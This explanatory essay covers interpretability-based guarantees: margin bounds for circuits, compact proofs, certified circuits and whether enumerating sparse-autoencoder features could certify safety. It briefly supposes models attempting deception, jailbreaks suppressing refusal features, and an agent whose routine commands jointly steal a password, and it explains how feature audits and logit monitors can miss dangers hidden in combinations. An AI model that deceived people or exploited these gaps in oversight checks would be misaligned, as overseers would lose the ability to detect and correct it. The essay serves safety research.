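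Finding internal measures is the hardest of these. Nanda and colleagues could compute restricted loss because they had already identified the five frequencies in a trained network, but a researcher watching a new network train would not know which frequencies to check. Researchers have no comparably complete account of how models answer exam questions. The tipping point that Du and colleagues found at a loss of 2.2 could therefore come from a mechanism that appeared at that loss or from one that had been growing for some time.

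## When a bound on scores guarantees a decision

Greedy decoding depends only on which logit is highest, so a circuit can get every logit slightly wrong and still make the same decision as the model. The margin determines how large the errors can be without changing the decision.

### Twice the error

Let $z_t$ be the model's logit for token $t$, and $z'_t$ the circuit's logit for the same token on the same input. Suppose that no logit is off by more than $e$:

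$$|z'_t - z_t| \le e \quad \text{for every token } t .$$

At worst, the circuit lowers the model's top token by $e$ and raises the runner-up by $e$, so the gap between them shrinks by $2e$. Every other token starts at least as far behind and can gain no more. The top token therefore still leads by at least $\Delta - 2e$, where $\Delta$ is the model's margin, and the decision cannot change if

$$\Delta > 2e .$$

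With a margin of 1.3, an error of up to 0.6 in each score can't change the top token, because it keeps a lead of at least 0.1. An error of 0.7 could put the runner-up 0.1 ahead. Often the runner-up won't overtake the top token, since that takes nearly the largest possible errors, in opposite directions, on those two tokens. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, prove this condition as a lemma and use it to argue that one model can contain many circuits for the same task.

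The condition is stricter than necessary when the errors are similar across tokens. A circuit that adds 5 to every logit has $e = 5$ but makes the same decisions as the model. The decision is guaranteed to match if the spread of the errors (the highest signed error minus the lowest) is smaller than the margin. For a choice between two named tokens, such as "Mary" and "John", the factor of two disappears, and the choice is guaranteed to match if the error in the logit difference is smaller than the logit difference itself.

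A bound on KL divergence can also guarantee that a decision stays the same. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of $D$ on one input cannot change the decision if the top token's probability exceeds the next one's by more than $\sqrt{2D}$. For example, a divergence of 0.03 cannot change the decision if the top token leads by 25 percentage points or more.

### From one input to many

Some inputs will have margins that are too small. Let $E$ be the largest logit error on an input. The circuit and the model can disagree only if the margin is at most $2e$ or the error is above $e$, so

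$$P(\text{disagree}) \le P(\Delta \le 2e) + P(E > e) .$$

This holds for every $e$, so a researcher can try several values and keep the lowest total. Here is a made-up example.

| $e$ | Inputs with margin $2e$ or less | Inputs with error above $e$ | Bound on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1% | 20% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| 1 | 6% | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 18% | 0% | 18% |

The best of these bounds is 6.5%, but the true rate could be much lower because many inputs with small margins will have small errors.

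A researcher who can run both the circuit and the model on every input can count the disagreements directly, without the bound. The bound is useful when a proof limits the error on inputs that nobody has run. The second term is then zero, and only the model's margins need to be estimated. If none of 3,000 randomly drawn inputs has a margin of $2e$ or less, the share of such inputs is below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

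A small average error is much weaker evidence. Suppose $E$ averages 0.1 and every margin is 1.3. A disagreement requires an error of at least 0.65, so the circuit could disagree on no inputs, or on up to 15% of them if it is exact on the rest. If every margin is 0.15 instead, an error of 0.1 on each input could reverse every decision.

### Finding the largest number

A guarantee needs a limit on the error that holds for every input in some set. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed how an explanation of a model can help to prove such a limit in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

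In these models, the attention head attends about 3.4 times as much to any number as to the number just below it, so the largest number gets most of the attention, and the head copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy. The guarantee is therefore about decisions, although proving each decision means showing that the correct number's logit exceeds all the others.

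| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simplified inputs | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also assume the worst for some parts | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. If a model is right on certain simplified inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), it must also be right on the original input. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

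The third proof avoids checking every combination of those three numbers. For example, the last number in the input affects the logits directly as well as through attention. The proof assumes that the direct effect is always the most harmful one any last number could have, rather than calculating it for each pair of largest and last numbers. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation, because it replaces the actual effect with the worst possible one.

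These worst cases may not be able to occur together. Suppose one part of a model adds $y$ to a score and another subtracts $y$, where $y$ is between 0 and 63. The total is always zero, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately gets −63. Gross and colleagues reduced this gap by moving the variation that two parts share into a single term. Without this step, the short proof guarantees an accuracy of only 34.9%. The models are right more than 99% of the time in all of these cases, so a low bound is evidence that the proof is weak rather than the model.

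Among proofs of the same length that treat attention as depending only on the size of each number, the bound was tighter for models whose attention came closer to working that way. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, because accurate explanations lead to tighter bounds and simple ones to shorter proofs.

The main obstacle is that small errors can add up. The attention scores in these models come from multiplying four matrices, and a single pattern explains nearly all of the product, so the researchers could replace the product with that pattern and lose little. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error within a single attention head was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound on accuracy worthless.

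The worst-case error grows quickly with depth. Suppose a circuit introduces an error of 0.01 in each layer, and each layer can multiply the errors it receives by up to 1.5. After 12 layers the error could be 2.6, so a decision is guaranteed only if its margin is above 5.15. After 36 layers the error could be about 44,000. Real errors partly cancel, but a proof can use this only if somebody can explain why. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation, and suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with typical-case estimates.

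### Certified circuits in image networks

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) apply automatic verification to circuits. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a continuous range. To compare a circuit with the full model, they join the two into one network that receives a single image and outputs both sets of logits. The verifier checks whether the two sets can differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$. To find a circuit, they start from the full network and remove one component at a time, but only if the verifier can still certify the remaining circuit.

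They certify two kinds of range. The first covers all images close to a few chosen ones, with fixed replacement values outside the circuit. The second keeps the image fixed and lets the replacement values vary over everything the model computes on nearby images. A circuit's quality can depend on the choice of ablation, and the second guarantee addresses this problem, but only for replacement values within that range.

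In a network that recognises handwritten digits, only 19.2% of the circuits found without certification stayed within the tolerance for all nearby images. In a small photograph classifier, 46.5% did. Certified circuits pass by construction and were only slightly larger, with an average of 15.8 neurons rather than 12.6 for the digits. But each took about ten minutes to find for the digits and 50 minutes for the photographs, while a search without certification took less than a second.

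The main certificate covers only the logit of the correct class, so it does not guarantee the decision. Suppose the model gives the correct class a logit of 8 and the runner-up a logit of 5, and the tolerance is 2, as in the digit experiment. A circuit that gives them logits of 7 and 9 satisfies the certificate but chooses the wrong class.

Hadad and colleagues also tested two other properties on the digit network, which has 34 neurons (24 in its hidden layers and ten outputs).

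| Property certified for all nearby images | Average neurons in certified circuits | Ordinary circuits with this property |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class's logit within 2 of the model's | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Every logit within 4 of the model's | 28.1 | 6.0% |
| Winner keeps at least half of its original lead over the runner-up | 12.0 | 73.0% |

The margin condition needs a bound on every logit, but a tolerance of 4 only protects margins above 8, and meeting that tolerance required most of the network. The last property comes closest to guaranteeing the decision, and the smallest circuits were enough for it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the tolerances are not equivalent and a third class could still overtake both the winner and the runner-up. Still, it suggests that a circuit can be much smaller if it only has to preserve the answer.

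The certified ranges are narrow, with each input value allowed to change by at most 0.01 in these experiments. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of 0.05, the certified digit circuits grew to 28.8 neurons and so simplified the network much less. The largest network they tested had 72 convolutional filters, the components they searched over, and even at that size some checks timed out. Nobody has produced a comparable certificate for a circuit in a large language model.

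### A stable list of parts

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) instead guarantee that the list of components in a circuit does not depend too much on the examples used to find it. Their method works with any search algorithm, and they have applied it to GPT-2 small.

1. Take the set of example prompts and delete each one at random with probability $p$.
2. Run the search on the prompts that remain, and repeat the whole process 1,000 times.
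3. Keep a component if the search selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, such as 95%. Reject it if the search leaves it out equally often. Otherwise, treat it as undecided and leave it out.

The method tolerates a number of edits to the example set (additions, deletions or replacements) given by

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor .$$

The edits don't affect a run that deletes every edited prompt. For $r$ added prompts, this has probability $p^r$, so a component's share of the votes can fall by at most $1 - p^r$. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, one edit can reduce the share from 95% to 55% at worst, which is still a majority. Two edits could reduce it to 31%, so the method tolerates only one.

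Anani and colleagues state that a certified component's status stays the same after up to $r$ edits. The formula supports the slightly weaker claim that these edits can't switch a component from certified in to certified out. They can still make it undecided. For example, a search might always select a particular head unless one unusual prompt is present. If adding that prompt reduces the head's share from 100% to 60%, the head still has a majority but falls below the 95% needed for certification, so it becomes undecided.

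Tolerating many edits requires throwing away most of the data in each run. The paper reports guarantees for up to 59 edits, and tolerating all 59 requires $p$ to be at least 98.8%. Throwing away that much data is only practical with a large set of examples.

The certificate covers neither logits nor decisions. A search that returned the same 26 useless heads for any set of prompts would get the strongest possible certificate. Anani and colleagues measured accuracy separately and found that leaving out undecided components usually improved it. On IOI, their certified circuit in GPT-2 small reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the model's connections, while the ordinary EAP-IG circuit needed 30%. On photographs, certified circuits were right 95% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary ones. These are good results, but they come from tests, and guaranteeing them would require a separate proof.

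### Same answers, different circuits

A bound on scores guarantees the decision when the margin is large enough, but the reverse does not hold. If a proof shows only that a model always prefers "Mary" to "John", the margin could be 0.01 or 10, so the proof can't be used to work out how much more error would change the decision.

A bound on scores is useful even when the margin is too small to guarantee the decision, because it also limits how much sampled outputs can change. If every logit is within $e$ of the model's, every probability is within a factor of $\exp(2e)$ of the model's. For an error of 0.6, that factor is 3.3.

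Neither kind of guarantee identifies the mechanism. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are each 0 or 1. The output combines several components by exclusive or, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. One component computes $x_2$, another $x_1$ and another $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and the full network outputs $x_2$. The first component alone is a perfect circuit. So are the other two together, because

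$$x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2 .$$

The two circuits share no components, and each stops working if any of its components is removed. Both match the full network exactly on every possible input, so a complete proof about the outputs cannot show which one is the mechanism.

Chen and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity in GPT-2. They searched for an IOI circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both scored the correct name higher than the other name on every prompt when zeros replaced everything else. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46. Across 20 such searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

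They also found a circuit with just three connections that was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to head 10.7, then to the output. Head 10.7 is a surprising part of a successful circuit, because in the full model it lowers the correct name's logit. One possible explanation is that the circuit gives the head only the content to copy, with no information about where to attend. The head would then attend equally to every word and lower the logit of each name. "John" appears twice, so its logit would fall further than that of "Mary", leaving "Mary" ahead. If so, the circuit gets most answers right in a way that has little to do with how the full model does it.

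Chen and colleagues use the margin lemma to explain why such circuits should exist. They treat each connection as adding a fixed amount to the logits, so a circuit's effect is the sum of these amounts. A large model has so many possible circuits that two of them must have the same sum after rounding. Their logits are then nearly equal, and if both are close to the full model's, both circuits make the same decisions as the model.

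The last condition is an assumption. Two circuits can have similar logits that are both far from the model's, and the counting argument doesn't rule this out. The argument also applies to only a small number of logits. Its formula counts one connection per attention head and MLP, or 156 in GPT-2 small, which allows at most $2^{156}$ circuits. Even if rounding left only two possible values for each logit, the count could force two circuits to match on fewer than 156 logits, enough for 77 prompts with two names each. It couldn't cover all of the roughly 50,000 logits for a single prompt. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for multiple circuits than the theorem is.

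A more demanding target reduces the ambiguity but does not remove it. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with a loss that depended only on the task, the two least similar circuits shared 6.4% of their combined connections. When they matched the full output distribution, the minimum overlap rose to 34%, but the circuits were larger and slightly less accurate on the task. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra connections preserve other parts of the model's output, which may have nothing to do with choosing the right name.

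### Near ties and long answers

The inputs that the margin condition leaves out are often the ones that matter most. On IOI, GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56 and its 99.3% success rate imply a standard deviation of about 1.45, if the differences follow a bell curve. A circuit whose logits are all within 0.6 of the model's is then certain to choose the same name as the model on about 95% of prompts. But the other 5% include about 93% of the model's errors, because most errors have small margins. The guarantee would cover nearly all of the model's successes and almost none of its failures. (Small margins alone don't explain why the manual IOI circuit misses so many errors.)

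The condition also applies to only one token at a time. It compares the circuit and the model on the same text, but once they choose different tokens, they continue from different texts. A bound on the error for any given text then no longer limits how far the two answers can diverge.

To test a whole answer, a researcher can feed the model's greedy answer to the circuit and compare their token choices at every position. If the choices all match, the circuit would have written the same answer by itself. If its choice differs from the model's at position $i$ with probability $q_i$, the chance that the two answers differ anywhere is at most the sum of the $q_i$. Keeping that sum below 1% for 500 tokens requires an average $q_i$ below 0.002%.

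Near ties make such a low rate hard to prove. If the margin is large enough at 99% of positions and the remaining 1% are spread at random, only 0.7% of 500-token answers would avoid every near tie. The circuit may well choose the same token as the model at every near tie, but the margin condition can't guarantee this for more than 99% of these answers.

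## What an enumeration of features could certify

A guarantee about a circuit compares one part of a model with the whole, but a safety guarantee has to cover the whole model on every input, including inputs nobody has thought of. For this reason, some researchers hope to check a list of features rather than inputs.

### The original proposal

In *Interpretability*, a research prompt for a 2021 funding call, Chris Olah asked for ways to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can understand, so that auditors could catch unanticipated safety problems. Elhage, Hume and colleagues, including Olah, made this more specific in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). (Most of them worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude.) They wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and thought the most promising tool would be the ability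 to identify every feature. A claim about all possible inputs could then become a claim about every feature on a list. They called this a significant step towards showing that certain kinds of circuits don't exist, which is less than a proof of safety.

Elhage and colleagues hoped that a list of a model's features would support claims such as "no deception feature takes part in circuits X, Y and Z". They did not plan to show that the list contained no deception feature at all. They explain in a footnote that a model that represents the world will also represent bad behaviour, which it needs to do to summarise a crime novel, for example. The main obstacle was superposition. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so researchers can't read the list off the neurons.

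Olah (2023) wrote in the informal note *Interpretability Dreams* that a claim such as "this model will never lie" is unusual in machine learning because it concerns the worst case on unfamiliar inputs, while the field normally deals with averages over a known distribution. He thought a complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over", but called the idea vague and highly speculative.

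The lists soon became much longer. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first released in 2024, reports features in Claude 3 Sonnet for unsafe code, deception, power seeking and criminal information. It cautions that the existence of these features alone shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that a satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the features' circuits. It also acknowledges that it hasn't shown any feature to be useful for safety.

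In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how features combine on individual prompts. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they judged the insight satisfactory for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) recommends a more modest use, arguing that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. Ruling out danger would require a complete list of features, though a partial list is enough to discover a dangerous one.

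### A thousand features

Suppose a harmful token's logit starts 1.0 below the highest logit. The model has 1,000 features that each add 0.4 to the harmful token's logit when active and have no other effect.

| Features active | Added to the harmful token's logit | Does it win? | Number of such combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | No | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.8 | No | 499,500 |
| 3 | 1.2 | Yes | 166,167,000 |

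Someone who checks the features one at a time will clear all of them, and so will someone who checks every pair. But any three together make the harmful token win, and the number of triples is

$$\binom{1000}{3} = \frac{1000 \times 999 \times 998}{6} = 166{,}167{,}000 .$$

At 1,000 runs a second, a computer could check every triple on one prompt in about 46 hours. Real dictionaries can be far larger. One with 10 million features has about $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ triples, which would take about five billion years to check at the same rate.

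Working with the score avoids the list of triples. If at most two of the features can be active together, they add at most 0.8 and the harmful token loses. The contributions don't have to be equal either. If feature $i$ adds at most $c_i$ and at most $k$ features can be active, then

$$\text{total added} \le c_{(1)} + c_{(2)} + \dots + c_{(k)} + \varepsilon ,$$

where $c_{(1)}, \dots, c_{(k)}$ are the $k$ largest contributions and $\varepsilon$ is the most that anything else could add. In the example, $\varepsilon$ has to be below 0.2, which is half the contribution of a single feature.

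Something similar may happen in real models, though with refusals instead of harm. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes a search for features that make models refuse dangerous requests. Better-aligned models appear to spread refusal over more features, so removing any one changes the behaviour less. Tests of single features could therefore miss what the features do together.

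The ceiling of 0.8 depends on three assumptions: the list contains everything that affects the token, the contributions add, and no more than two of the features are ever active together.

### What the list leaves out

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation imperfectly. If $h$ is an activation after the last layer, we can write

$$h = b + \sum_i s_i d_i + r ,$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $s_i$ is how strongly it is active, and $r$ is the part that the autoencoder missed. The model uses all of $h$ to compute its logits, so $r$ can raise the harmful token's logit even if every listed feature is harmless.

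Shi and colleagues report that the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations. If the other 35% is missing, the error is typically 59% as long as the activation, measured from the mean. Suppose an activation pointing straight at the harmful token would add 10 to its logit. An error 59% as long in the same direction could add 5.9, far more than the 0.2 allowed in the example. Most errors point elsewhere, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case unless somebody can rule it out.

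Larger dictionaries help up to a point. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, researchers fitted the unexplained share of the variance for a dictionary of $n$ features as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317} .$$

This gives 22% for a million features and never falls below 18.6%. Shi and colleagues caution that this floor is extrapolated, not proven. They also warn against comparing these figures with those from circuit tracing, where 39% of the influence in one 18-layer model, weighted by path strength, ran through errors.

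The share of variance is also a poor guide to how much behaviour is missing. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that isolated a component of the activations for a concept, which accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance. Swapping this component for another concept's put the other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. Nobody has reported a replication, and the models are proprietary. But if the result holds more widely, the missing 20% or so of the variance could contain the entire cause of a behaviour.

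A small error doesn't prove that the list is right either. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on synthetic data with known features, some of which tended to occur together. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no autoencoder recovered the full set of features, and about ten times too many features were active. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), even a mathematically optimal dictionary can leave a feature in the error if that feature varies widely while all the listed features are off. Sensible-looking descriptions also don't prove that the list is right. Shi and colleagues cite a test of how accurately written descriptions predict when a feature is active. Trained autoencoders scored 0.90, and autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from random starting values scored 0.87.

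Directions that mix several true features are less of a problem for the score check than for a check of features by name. If an autoencoder rebuilds an activation exactly, the contributions add up to the right logit even if the listed directions are mixed in this way, whereas calling such a direction "harmless" because of its label would be a mistake. However, the limit on how many features can be active would have to apply to the learned directions, and Plascencia's result suggests that this limit could be much higher than the one for the true features.

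An enumeration is especially likely to miss rare features. Shi and colleagues list two studies that trained each dictionary on 500 million tokens. A feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear about five times in that much text, so learning it would barely reduce the autoencoder's training loss.

### Effects that don't add

Contributions to a logit are nearly additive after the last layer, but features in earlier layers can reinforce or cancel one another in later computation.

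Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how much interactions between features matter. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one position, removed random subsets and let the rest of the model run. They fitted a sum of single-feature effects to 256 subsets and tested it on another 128. The share of the variance that the sum fails to predict is an estimate of the share due to interactions, apart from some fitting error.

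This share was above zero for the median prompt in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, but it was often small, such as 2.2% for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B. Adding a term for each pair of features improved the predicted ranking of unseen subsets in all 18 settings where Ma and colleagues tried it.

The sums did much worse at predicting the effect of steering, in which researchers add feature directions to change a model's behaviour. With 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B, single effects left 64% of the variance in the response to exam questions unexplained, and pairs left 39%.

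To see what these figures would mean for the ceiling, suppose that 16 of the thousand features each switch on and off at random. Their summed contribution to the logit has a standard deviation of 0.8. If interactions account for 2.2% of the total variance, they typically move the logit by about 0.12, which is within the allowance of 0.2. If they account for 64%, they typically move it by about 1.1, which is more than the harmful token's deficit. These are typical shifts, but a certificate requires a bound on the largest possible shift, which Ma and colleagues did not try to establish.

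Experiments on GPT-2 small suggest one way additivity could fail. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim took activations from just before the second layer and rotated them in random directions. For activations from real text, the model's output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. For artificial activations with the same mean and covariance, the output began to change immediately. He calls the flat region around a real activation a plateau.

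Heimersheim's explanation is that the model corrects errors. A real activation has roughly 100 active features out of perhaps 20,000, and a random disturbance turns on many of the others very slightly. Overlapping features cause such weak signals all the time, so a model that uses superposition would need to suppress them. A commenter objected that any model that treats similar texts similarly should have plateaus, with or without superposition. Heimersheim agreed that his results can't establish superposition, but replied that the objection doesn't explain how the model stays insensitive to disturbances. When he disturbed the last layer instead, the difference between real and random activations disappeared, which suggests the layers in between suppress the disturbance.

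(He also found that moving towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving in a random direction. He became less confident of this in September 2024, after finding that the choice of baseline might explain much of it.)

Testing features one at a time can be badly misleading if later layers suppress weak signals. Suppose those layers remove the first 0.6 of the features' combined signal and triple whatever is left.

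| Features active | Combined signal | Added to the harmful token's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Each feature appears to add nothing by itself, so a ceiling computed by adding their individual effects would be zero for any number of features. But three of them together add 1.8, and the harmful token easily scores highest.

Plateaus may not absorb an autoencoder's errors. Heimersheim used random directions, but an autoencoder's errors aren't random, because they are partly predictable from the activation. In tests that Shi and colleagues review, the damage from such errors grew in proportion to their size, with no sign of a flat region. Heimersheim also measured the output by KL divergence, which is barely sensitive to rare tokens.

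### How many features can be active together

Nothing in a transformer limits how many features can be active on one prompt. Some autoencoders use only a fixed number at a time, but this limits the description rather than the model, and whatever the description leaves out ends up in the reconstruction error.

Heimersheim's rough figures imply that an average feature is active 0.5% of the time. About five of a thousand such features would be active at once, adding 2.0 to the harmful token's logit. Rarer features coincide less often, but if each of the thousand is active on 0.01% of prompts, independently of the others, three or more still occur together on about 154 prompts in a million. Related features are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher.

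A test can estimate how often three features coincide on ordinary prompts, but a user who wants the harmful output will look for a prompt that combines them. Olah has described a similar problem from his early work at Anthropic, when he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He found neat partial explanations, but they failed on the full range of training text, where the same components often did mainly other things. He worries much more about explanations that hold only on a narrow set of inputs than about general ones that are incomplete. A limit on co-activation measured on ordinary text could easily fail on prompts written to combine the features.

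Jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training) also suppress some of the features in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*. Suppose one refusal feature provides 0.3 of the winning token's lead of 1.0. When a jailbreak suppresses it, the harmful token needs only 0.7 to win, and two harmful features are enough. A sound ceiling therefore has to assume that every refusal feature is off, unless somebody can prove that it stays on.

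### Three certificates

Even if all the assumptions hold, the ceiling of 0.8 guarantees less than it seems to. It leaves the harmful token 0.2 logits behind, so greedy decoding never chooses it. If there are only two candidates, however, sampling at a temperature of 1 can choose it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{0.2}} \approx 0.45 .$$

A developer therefore has to decide what a certificate should promise.

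| Certificate | What it rules out | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score ceiling: the harmful token always stays at least $m$ logits behind | Choosing the token greedily, or sampling it with a probability above $1/(1+e^m)$ at temperature 1 | Harm that doesn't depend on particular tokens | A proven limit on everything that can raise the token's logit, and many false alarms |
| Never chosen: the harmful token never has the highest logit | Choosing the token greedily | Sampling, and how close the token came | A check of every case, or a formal proof about the network |
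| Probability bound: a harmful answer has a probability below $p$ | Harm more frequent than $p$, for stated prompts and decoding settings | Rarer harm, and other prompts | A proof or a very large sample, and a reliable judge of harm |

A score ceiling with a positive $m$ implies a never-chosen guarantee and also bounds the token's probability, but that bound is useful only if the gap is large. To keep the probability below one in a million, the harmful token has to stay about 13.8 logits behind. If two features can add 0.8, it has to start 14.6 behind. If there are 1,000 harmful tokens, each has to be another 6.9 logits behind to keep their total probability below the same limit.

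A never-chosen guarantee requires less of the model, but it can be harder to check. Suppose we know that at most two of the thousand features can be active. If we record only decisions, we have to run 500,501 combinations on each prompt (no features, each feature alone, and every pair). If we record logits and the features' contributions add, we need only the 1,001 runs with no features or one feature. Confirming that every pair adds would take the other 499,500 runs.

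Only the probability bound applies directly to whole answers, which are usually what matters. Existing methods for rare outputs estimate probabilities from samples or extrapolate them, so they don't certify a bound. The bound also has to be very small for a popular model, because one harmful answer in a million would mean about 1,000 harmful answers in a billion.

### Early warnings and false alarms

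A score can reveal a problem before any decision changes. In a comment on Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Olah suggested that models may try to deceive people before they can do so effectively, so researchers might detect such attempts in smaller models or earlier in training. He added that this could include finding hints of deceptive behaviour in the logits before the behaviour becomes likely.

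Suppose each harmful feature adds 0.1 at an early stage of training, then 0.2, 0.3 and finally 0.4. On a prompt with three such features, the total rises from 0.3 to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. A test of greedy decisions detects the change only at the last stage, but the logits show the increase from the start.

Olah suggested this in passing, without an experiment. One difficulty is knowing which logits to track, because whether "yes" is a lie depends on the question. A researcher would need questions that the model can demonstrably answer correctly, and could then track the logit of the false answer.

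A strict ceiling also flags many harmless cases. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever the harmful token comes within 0.2 logits of winning, which happens when two features are active. If each feature is active on 0.01% of prompts, independently of the others, exactly two are active on about 4,500 prompts in a million, and three or more, enough for the harmful token to win, are active on 154. The monitor would therefore give about 29 false alarms for every prompt on which the harmful token wins. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but also give less warning.

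A harmful token can have a high logit without the model being dangerous. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same logit, so every harmful token is close to the top on every prompt, although the model can't do anything. Capable models also give alarming words high logits in legitimate tasks, such as translating a threatening letter. False alarms are tolerable if a person only has to review the flagged cases, but they would be a serious problem if a developer had to eliminate every flagged case before releasing a model.

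### Danger in the combination

Checking a list of features for danger assumes that whatever makes a model dangerous will appear on the list. Critics trace this assumption to the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a model's whole computation consists of directions that each have a meaning a person could recognise. Good evidence supports the weaker claim that many concepts have such directions, but it doesn't guarantee that a list of them would include everything dangerous.

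A model may also act on something it doesn't represent explicitly, a possibility the philosopher Daniel Dennett raised about minds in general. A chess program can choose one move over another because a long search found that it led to better positions, without any internal quantity that represents the reason. Similarly, a language model might systematically mislead people because of many small habits, none of which is a feature for deception.

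Even explicit features can mean something different together. *PolySAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder with extra terms for products of features. One of these terms combines a "coffee" feature with a "star" feature and responds to text about Starbucks, which neither feature would suggest alone. Someone could inspect a feature for a household chemical and another for mixing liquids, approve both, and miss the danger of the two together.

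Defenders can point out that the proposal was always about circuits, which are combinations of features. There are enormously many features, but Olah argues that they seem to form families, such as neurons that respond to a given word in a given language, so researchers might understand a whole family at once. The thousand features are an ideal case, because a single rule ("each adds 0.4") covers them all. But a certificate based on such a rule is valid only if the rule has no exceptions. If one member of the family adds 0.7 instead, it can make the harmful token win with only one other feature.

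The score ceiling is a better answer. To produce a harmful token, any combination of features has to raise that token's logit above the others. A ceiling on the total after the last layer therefore covers every combination, including those nobody has imagined, without anyone having to name the features.

The hard part is then proving a limit on how many features can be active together. Features in the last layer depend on everything the earlier layers computed, so proving that at most two can be active together may require understanding all of that computation. Features in an early layer are closer to the words of the prompt and may be easier to limit, but they have more of the model left in which to interact. Ma and colleagues found that single effects usually predicted behaviour better in later layers. Random rotations of the same features showed a similar trend, so part of the improvement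 comes from having less of the model left to run.

A ceiling on tokens also can't deal with harm that doesn't come from any particular token. A malicious program uses the same brackets and variable names as a harmless one, and each command an AI agent issues can be routine even if the whole sequence steals a password.
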